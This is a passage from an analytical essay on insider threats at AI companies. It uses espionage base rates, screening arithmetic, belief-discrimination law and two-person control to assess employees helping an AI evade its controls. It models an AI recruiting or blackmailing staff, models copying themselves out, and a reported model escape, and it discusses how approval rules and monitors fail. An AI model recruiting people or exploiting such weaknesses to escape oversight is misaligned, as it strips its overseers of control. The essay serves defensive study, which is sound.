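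People show the same confidence about groups of insiders. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider cases. Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected disasters, so their guide explains how trust fails but doesn't show how often this happens.

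### What moved 209 Americans to spy

The best long-run count comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre that studies why trusted people betray secrets. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, and groups them by when they began. Montes falls within its scope, but Fuchs and Hall do not, because Fuchs was not American and Hall began before 1947.

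| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| **Main motive: money** | 44% | 63% | 37% | 49% |
| **Main motive: divided loyalties** | 22% | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| **Main motive: grievance** | 17% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| **Volunteered** | 51% | 64% | 59% | 58% |

The last column is calculated from Herbig's counts, and the volunteering figures leave out two people. Most of the remaining spies wanted to please someone, and a few were coerced or wanted excitement or recognition.

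"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. The category includes committed communists, but also people who wanted to help the country where their parents were born, so fewer than a quarter of the spies may have been ideological in the sense that matters here. Only 20 of the 209 spies acted from divided loyalties alone, but 65 had divided loyalties among their motives, including 30 of the 67 who began spying after 1990.

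The recent rise has several possible causes. Herbig points to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties working in sensitive jobs. Prosecutors have also widened what they treat as espionage, so the later figures include more leakers and unregistered foreign agents. Ancestry does not explain the whole rise, since 13 of those 30 people were born in the United States.

Money became a less common motive for spying after the 1980s, a decade in which many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. A desire for money can also hide another motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, later said that he had wanted the money as proof that he was not a failure. Herbig's team assigned motives from published accounts, not interviews, and she describes the ranking of several motives as a subjective judgement.

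More than half of the spies volunteered, as Fuchs and Hall did. An institution that watched only for recruiters would have missed the volunteers. Of the 87 who were recruited, friends or relatives recruited 30 and foreign intelligence services recruited the rest.

All these figures describe people who were found out. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly other cases, some secret and some undiscovered. The spies missing from the study may differ from those in it. Someone who tries to sell secrets may approach an undercover FBI agent, and a successful seller may attract attention by spending more than he earns. A careful believer who wants no money avoids both risks, so the study probably understates the share who acted from conviction. Even among those found out, 56 of the 209 spied for five years or more.

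### A cautious base rate

To turn these cases into a rate, one needs the number of people who could have spied. At least 138 of the 209 held a security clearance when they began. Another 62 held none, and many of those relied on an accomplice who had one. The US government reported about 4.2 million people with clearances in October 2015, but it published no regular total for most of the period. If the average from 1947 to 2015 was 3 million, there were 207 million clearance-years (one person holding a clearance for one year), and the known rate was

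138 / 207 million ≈ 1 spy per 1.5 million clearance-years.

Assuming people held a security clearance for ten years on average, about one holder in 150,000 became a known spy. Divided loyalties were the main motive for about a quarter of all 209 known spies. If that share was the same among spies with clearances, about one clearance holder in 600,000 became a known spy mainly for ideological reasons.

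That figure is a minimum because it counts only the spies who were discovered. If the authorities discovered only a tenth of the ideological spies, the true rate would be one in 60,000. In the earlier example of 2,000 people with sensitive access, the chance of at least one such spy over ten years would then be about 3%, compared with 0.3% at the recorded rate. The rate may be higher still among people who handle material that a foreign state badly wants, since most people with clearances never do.

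Historians have identified four Soviet sources who worked at Los Alamos during the war: Fuchs, Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. All four were sympathetic to communism. If the laboratory employed 4,000 people, they made up one in 1,000, which is 600 times the recorded rate of ideological spies among all people with security clearances.

Los Alamos is an extreme case, and people remember it partly because of its spies. It held the world's most valuable secret while the Soviet Union was an ally and many educated people admired it. Even so, an average over millions of clerks, soldiers and engineers may reveal little about one laboratory where a particular belief is common and the work seems to decide the future. An AI company may be more like that laboratory than like the average institution.

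### How far the comparison with AI holds

The three spies' reasons resemble arguments that people now make about AI. Montes thought she was protecting the victims of her employer's policy, and someone who believed a company was mistreating its models might see helping them the same way. Hall feared what one country would do with a monopoly, and a researcher could have the same fear about one company or government controlling the most capable AI. Fuchs wanted to help build a new world, and his motive is the closest of the three to successionism. But only a small fraction of the people who shared each spy's opinions ever passed on secrets.

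A spy for the Soviet Union or Cuba had the support of a state, whose officers could advise and encourage him and which could sometimes give him a home. Eight of the 209 Americans in Herbig's study escaped prosecution by defecting. Montes felt that the Cubans respected her and were "very good" to her. An AI system could offer conversation, praise and perhaps money, but it has no country where a helper could live safely.

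Communists also had a settled doctrine, parties they could join and a government whose conduct they could examine. Someone thinking of helping an AI would know much less about its aims. That uncertainty should hold him back, but only if he recognises it, and Hall's case suggests that he might not. Hall could study the record of a real state and still misjudged it badly enough to say so fifty years later.

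Personal attachment could partly take the place of commitment to a cause. Of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1990, 22 acted at least partly to please a friend, relative or handler. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, gave classified information to a 27-year-old graduate student with whom he was having an affair. His lawyer said he had acted out of love and had not meant to harm the United States. People can also become attached to chatbots, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed.

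An AI would differ most from a foreign intelligence service in how it recruits. Marta Rita Velázquez, whom Herbig identifies as the student who introduced Montes to the Cubans, had to meet Montes, become her friend and learn her views before she could approach her. A widely used AI model talks to thousands of people at once, and inside an AI company it may talk to nearly every employee each day.

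Reaching more people also creates more witnesses. Suppose each employee an AI asks for help has a chance *s* of agreeing and a chance *r* of reporting the request, and that everyone else ignores it. If the AI asks one person at a time, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

s / (s + r).

If one employee in 1,000 would agree to help an AI and one in ten would report it, an AI asking employees one at a time has about a 1% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. Asking 2,000 employees at once would produce, on average, two helpers and 200 reports, so the AI would succeed only if a helper could act before the company responded. The company can also record what its own system says to employees, an advantage that no one at Los Alamos had over Soviet intelligence. Reports and records protect the company only if someone takes the warnings seriously, which the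 Army failed to do with Hasan.

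## Screening, shared control and their costs

An AI company can guard against a committed insider by vetting applicants and monitoring staff to find the person, or by arranging the work so that no single person can help an AI get past its controls. Vetting and monitoring work badly when very few people would help an AI and nobody can read their intentions.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are willing collaborators. It gives everyone a test that catches 80% of willing collaborators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. No known interview, questionnaire or computer program can predict so accurately what someone would do for an AI. On average, the results would be:

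| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing (2 people)** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **Everyone else (1,998 people)** | 99.9 | 1,898.1 |

The company would flag about 100 innocent people to find one or two willing ones, so under 2% of those flagged would be willing. The test would also have a 36% chance of missing at least one of the two willing people.

If *b* is the share of staff who are willing, *s* the share of them the test catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are willing is

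s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Because *b* is so small, the share of flagged people who are willing depends almost entirely on *f*. For that share to reach even half, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 1,250.

A second test of the same quality, given only to those who failed the first, would flag about five innocent people and 1.3 willing ones. That is a large improvement, but it requires the errors in the two tests to be unrelated, and an employee who fails one interview because they are nervous or outspoken will probably fail the next.

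The US National Research Council found the same problem with lie detectors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), it imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Examiners could reduce the false alarms to about 40, but they would then miss eight of the ten spies. Ana Montes, for example, passed a polygraph while spying for Cuba.

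The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. If a flag leads only to a second look at someone's access records, a hundred mistakes may be tolerable. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose a twentieth of its staff to remove one or two people who had not yet done anything wrong.

### Why testing for opinions works even worse

A company might find it easier to test for beliefs than for intentions. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 employees are successionists, including both willing collaborators. A test for successionism with the same accuracy would flag 80 successionists and 95 other people. On average, 1.6 of those 175 people, or 0.9%, would be willing collaborators. That is about half the rate for the first test.

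Even a perfect test for the belief would flag 98 people who would never act. If successionists acted only as often as people who felt a duty of jihad, probably none of the 100 people flagged would be willing to act.

Screening employees for these beliefs would also miss people with other motives, such as an employee who is attached to one model and has no opinion about whether AI should succeed humanity. Screening also depends on honest answers, and someone planning to deceive their employer has the least reason to give them.

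The US government tried mass screening in 1947, when President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees. By 1950 investigators had checked about three million people. Seth Richardson, chair of the board that reviewed the cases, told a Senate subcommittee that the programme had uncovered no cases of espionage. The checks may have deterred some spies, and several Soviet sources had already left the government. But many employees lost their jobs or resigned after coming under suspicion for their opinions or friends.

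### Legal limits on judging employees by belief

In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers, and no general federal law stops a company from rejecting an applicant over political opinions. Federal law does forbid religious discrimination, and the agency that enforces it counts sincere moral beliefs as religious if people hold them as strongly as traditional religious views. Some successionists and AI-rights advocates might therefore qualify for protection.

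California, where several leading AI companies are headquartered, also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which would probably include campaigning for AI rights. A 1988 federal law bars most private companies from using lie detectors to screen staff.

British law gives beliefs more protection. The Equality Act 2010 covers philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. *Grainger v Nicholson*, a 2009 case about climate change, set out the test for which beliefs qualify. A belief must be genuine, serious, coherent and about a weighty aspect of human life. It must also be more than an opinion based on present information, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. In 2020 an employment tribunal ruled that ethical veganism qualified, and a belief that people should not mistreat conscious AI systems looks similar.

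Successionism is a harder case, because accepting human extinction may conflict with other people's rights. But in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), an appeal tribunal held that the requirement that a belief be worthy of respect excludes only extreme views, such as Nazism. A successionist who insists on consent could therefore have a good claim. An accelerationist's claim might fail if a tribunal regarded the view as an opinion about economic policy.

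European Union law forbids employment discrimination based on religion or belief, with exceptions for genuine job requirements and for measures necessary for public security. Data protection law prevents employers from collecting data on political opinions or philosophical beliefs unless a specific exception applies. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

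Two cases at the European Court of Human Rights show how much the type of post matters when employers screen people. In 1995 the court found that Germany had violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a language teacher, by dismissing her for her work in the Communist Party, noting that teaching languages carried no security risk in itself. In 1987 the court had accepted Sweden's refusal to employ Torsten Leander at a naval museum next to a restricted base, although he could not see the secret file on him. Ten years later the Swedish government admitted that it had never had grounds to call him a security risk, and paid him compensation.

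All these laws leave employers free to act on conduct. A company can dismiss an employee for copying a model without permission, whatever he believes, provided it would treat a colleague with different beliefs the same way.

### Suspicion and silence

Treating successionists as suspects, like firing them for their opinions, teaches them to keep quiet. An employee who expects a security interview may discuss his views only with people who share them. He may also come to believe that the company discriminates against people like him, a belief that Bélanger's survey linked to willingness to use violence for a cause.

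Screening would be a particular problem for welfare researchers, whose employer pays them to ask whether a control harms a model. They may sometimes conclude that it does. If screening treats that conclusion as a sign of disloyalty, the company will get reassuring research and won't learn whether its controls do harm.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing that partly concerned his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. Any scientist who followed the hearing could have concluded that it was dangerous to give unwelcome technical advice.

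Suspicion can also discourage the reports a company relies on. In the earlier example, four colleagues each had a 50% chance of reporting something odd, so the chance of at least one report was 94%. If they start to believe that a report will ruin someone who is probably innocent, and each one's chance of reporting falls to 25%, the chance of at least one report falls to 68%.

There is still a case for closer vetting in some posts. Perhaps a few dozen people at an AI company can approve the copying of a model's weights or change how the company monitors the model. A mistake about one of them could be irreversible, and they can choose whether to accept the checks when they take the job. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers workers with access to nuclear weapons or certain nuclear materials. Supervisors, doctors and security officials review each worker every year,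 and managers can take someone off sensitive work temporarily while they look into a concern.

Vetting only a small group keeps the number of false alarms manageable, though it doesn't make the test more accurate. If the company gave the first test to 50 people, and one in 1,000 people were willing to help an AI system against human control, nearly everyone it flagged would still be innocent. But it would flag only two or three people, so the company could examine each case carefully and let the person respond.

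The reply therefore supports giving everyone in a given post the same checks, and gives no reason to single out believers. The company could ask each person whether they would carry out a shutdown they disagreed with. A successionist who respects the company's authority can honestly answer yes, and anyone who answers no can take another job there without disgrace.

### Making one person insufficient

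Shared control means arranging sensitive work so that no one can complete it alone. With two-person approval, one employee proposes a step and another must agree before it happens. Limited access means people can reach only the systems their work requires, and only for as long as they need them. Independent review means someone outside the team, preferably outside its chain of command, checks the team's work.

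Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early proposal for shared control in AI, recommended it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most capable models. Nobody would have permanent access to the critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a colleague to grant it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology firms already worked this way and that rules on food, medical products and financial reporting contained similar safeguards.

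The great advantage of shared control is that the company doesn't have to know what anyone believes. Requiring a second signature restrains a successionist as well as an employee who has taken a bribe, is being blackmailed by an AI, or has made a mistake. Because the requirement applies to everyone, the company also isn't accusing anyone by imposing it.

Nuclear forces have the longest experience with shared control. Two US officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, and nobody is known to have launched one without authority. That record is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how often the rule stopped someone, since perhaps nobody tried.

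A two-person rule relies on colleagues who carry out their checks and report each other, and both have failed in the US Air Force. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people were supposed to check the missiles and did not, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing. In 2014 an investigation into cheating on proficiency tests implicated about 90 missile officers at a base in Montana. Some had shared answers to protect their careers, with no wish to misuse a weapon, and others had known about it and kept quiet.

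In finance, the best-known failure came from a lack of shared control. Nick Leeson traded in Singapore for Barings, a British bank, and also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. He hid his losses until they reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995. Banks now routinely separate the two jobs. Shared control has not ended fraud, because employees sometimes collude. In surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, around half of the cases involve more than one person, and these typically cost much more than frauds by one person.

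### Who chooses the second person

If each employee independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help an AI, a randomly chosen pair will both be willing about once in a million. But a company of 2,000 people contains almost two million possible pairs. The chance that it employs at least two willing people is

1 − 0.999^2000 − 2000 × 0.001 × 0.999^1999 ≈ 59%.

Both figures are correct, and the difference between them is the reason to assign approvers at random. If two willing people can arrange to approve each other's requests, the company is protected only if no such pair exists, and more likely than not one does. Random assignment gives a willing employee only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting another willing person as approver.

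Random assignment matters even more if willing employees are concentrated in the same teams. In the earlier example of 200 teams of ten, either everyone in a team is willing or nobody is. A willing employee whose approver comes from the same team is therefore certain to get a willing approver. The chance falls to about 1 in 180 if the approver is drawn from the whole company, and to 1 in 1,000 if the approver must come from another team.

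Companies can't choose approvers entirely at random, because an approver has to understand the request. An accountant, for example, couldn't check a change to a model's training. In practice, companies can choose at random from qualified people in several teams, though those people may still be friends or have worked together.

The second person also has to pay attention. Let *w* be the chance that the approver is willing to help, and *d* the chance that an honest approver recognises a harmful request. The chance that a harmful request succeeds is

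w + (1 − w) × (1 − d).

If *w* is 1 in 1,000 and *d* is 90%, the result is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from honest people who missed something. Once approvers are chosen at random, a company gains more from improving their attention than from investigating their beliefs.

It is hard to stay attentive when almost every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem with automated checks on the exercises the company uses to train models. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use too long. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

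Shared control should also work differently for starting and stopping a model. Requiring two people to release a model or widen its access makes a rash act less likely. But if suspending a model also took two people, one sympathiser could block a shutdown by withholding approval. It makes sense to let any of several people suspend a model alone, because a wrongful suspension causes delay but the company can reverse it.

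### What it costs

If each of 2,000 employees needed one approval a day, and each approval took a colleague five minutes, the company would spend about 167 hours a day on approvals, the work of 21 full-time employees. The interruptions would probably hurt productivity more than the lost minutes. A company therefore has to require approval only for its most dangerous steps, particularly since AI agents can take thousands of actions in the time a person needs to read one request.

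Anthropic has given some idea of how much other work security can displace. In the spring of 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Researchers also temporarily left model training to help. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

Isolating the most sensitive work from outside networks would be more burdensome. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) wrote in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A company has a reason to delay such measures if it expects its competitors to avoid them.

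### What companies and governments have promised

The most detailed public standard is the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it agree to limit who can access unreleased models' weights and to review those permissions at least every six months. They also agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who might get such access, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test the integrity of personnel. None of these measures requires a company to ask staff what they think about the future of AI.

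Signatories must also state which kinds of attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop, according to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The code treats AI models as possible insiders too, since a model might copy itself out or sabotage the company's work. Its measures deal with people and models separately, with background checks for people and sandboxes for models. None specifically addresses a person and a model working together, although each would make that harder.

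Companies describe similar measures. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company screens and regularly trains employees and contractors, monitors internal systems for unusual activity, and requires more than one person to approve access to model weights. Anthropic announced two-party authorisation a year earlier in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, as one of more than 100 security controls, and said it would keep improving protection against more sophisticated insiders.

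In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic confirmed that a second employee must approve access to weights. But it wrote that its security standard was designed for unsophisticated insiders and outside criminals, and that defending against "sophisticated insiders" would take more investment. It defined these as people who have continuing access to systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access, which would include a committed insider in such a post.

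The company has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical development work, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The records would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they would also let managers see much of what employees do, so the argument against driving people into silence applies here too. A company that uses one AI model to look for people helping another also has to be confident that the first model would report them.

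A case at Anthropic's suppliers shows why vetting has to include contractors. A few contractors at data-labelling firms used Anthropic's models for purposes outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, and nothing suggests that the contractors wanted to help an AI. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

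The US government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but the agreement seems to have no legal force. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the president's AI task force did not discuss any new laws at its first meeting.

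On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

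These promises mainly cover models reaching systems they shouldn't. An auditor could also check whether a second person really approves sensitive steps and whether former staff have lost their access, but the published commitments don't require it. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a client some reason to be lenient.

State laws add little for now. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good, as Transformer reported. In California, companies privately file their assessments of risk from internal use, and a single adviser in the governor's emergency office reviews them.

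### If the leaders favour succession

All these measures depend on the people in charge wanting them to work. Someone who runs a company can change the approval rule, choose the approvers, replace the head of security and decide what the auditor sees. If he believed that AI should replace humanity, he could lawfully relax the internal controls instead of breaking them. Employees who carried out his instructions would not be willing collaborators in the sense used here, since they would be obeying the institution. Screening could make things worse, because he could use it to find and remove people who objected.

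Companies have some checks on their leaders. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows its leaders to reject the internal safety group's recommendations, but a board committee oversees those decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that this committee can "supposedly" halt a release, and called the escape of OpenAI's models in July the most significant test of the arrangement so far.

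Anthropic (2023) adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, and has revised it several times. Since April 2026 the policy has allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to request an external review of the company's risk reports. The trust also approves the reviewers, so managers cannot pick them alone.

These checks work only if the directors or trustees disagree with the leader, learn in time what he is doing and have the power to stop him. A founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can usually replace directors who oppose him. Mark Zuckerberg has that control at Meta, though he isn't known to favour AI succeeding humanity.

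Staff could refuse to carry out a leader's plan, and widespread refusal might stop a plan that needed many of them. Some could also go to the authorities, and California law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. But a report helps only if someone outside the company can act on it. According to Transformer, even a governor who had read an alarming risk assessment could not compel the company to change course under California's current law. A government with the power to suspend a model could overrule a company's leaders, but the same problem would return if the officials with that power favoured succession themselves.
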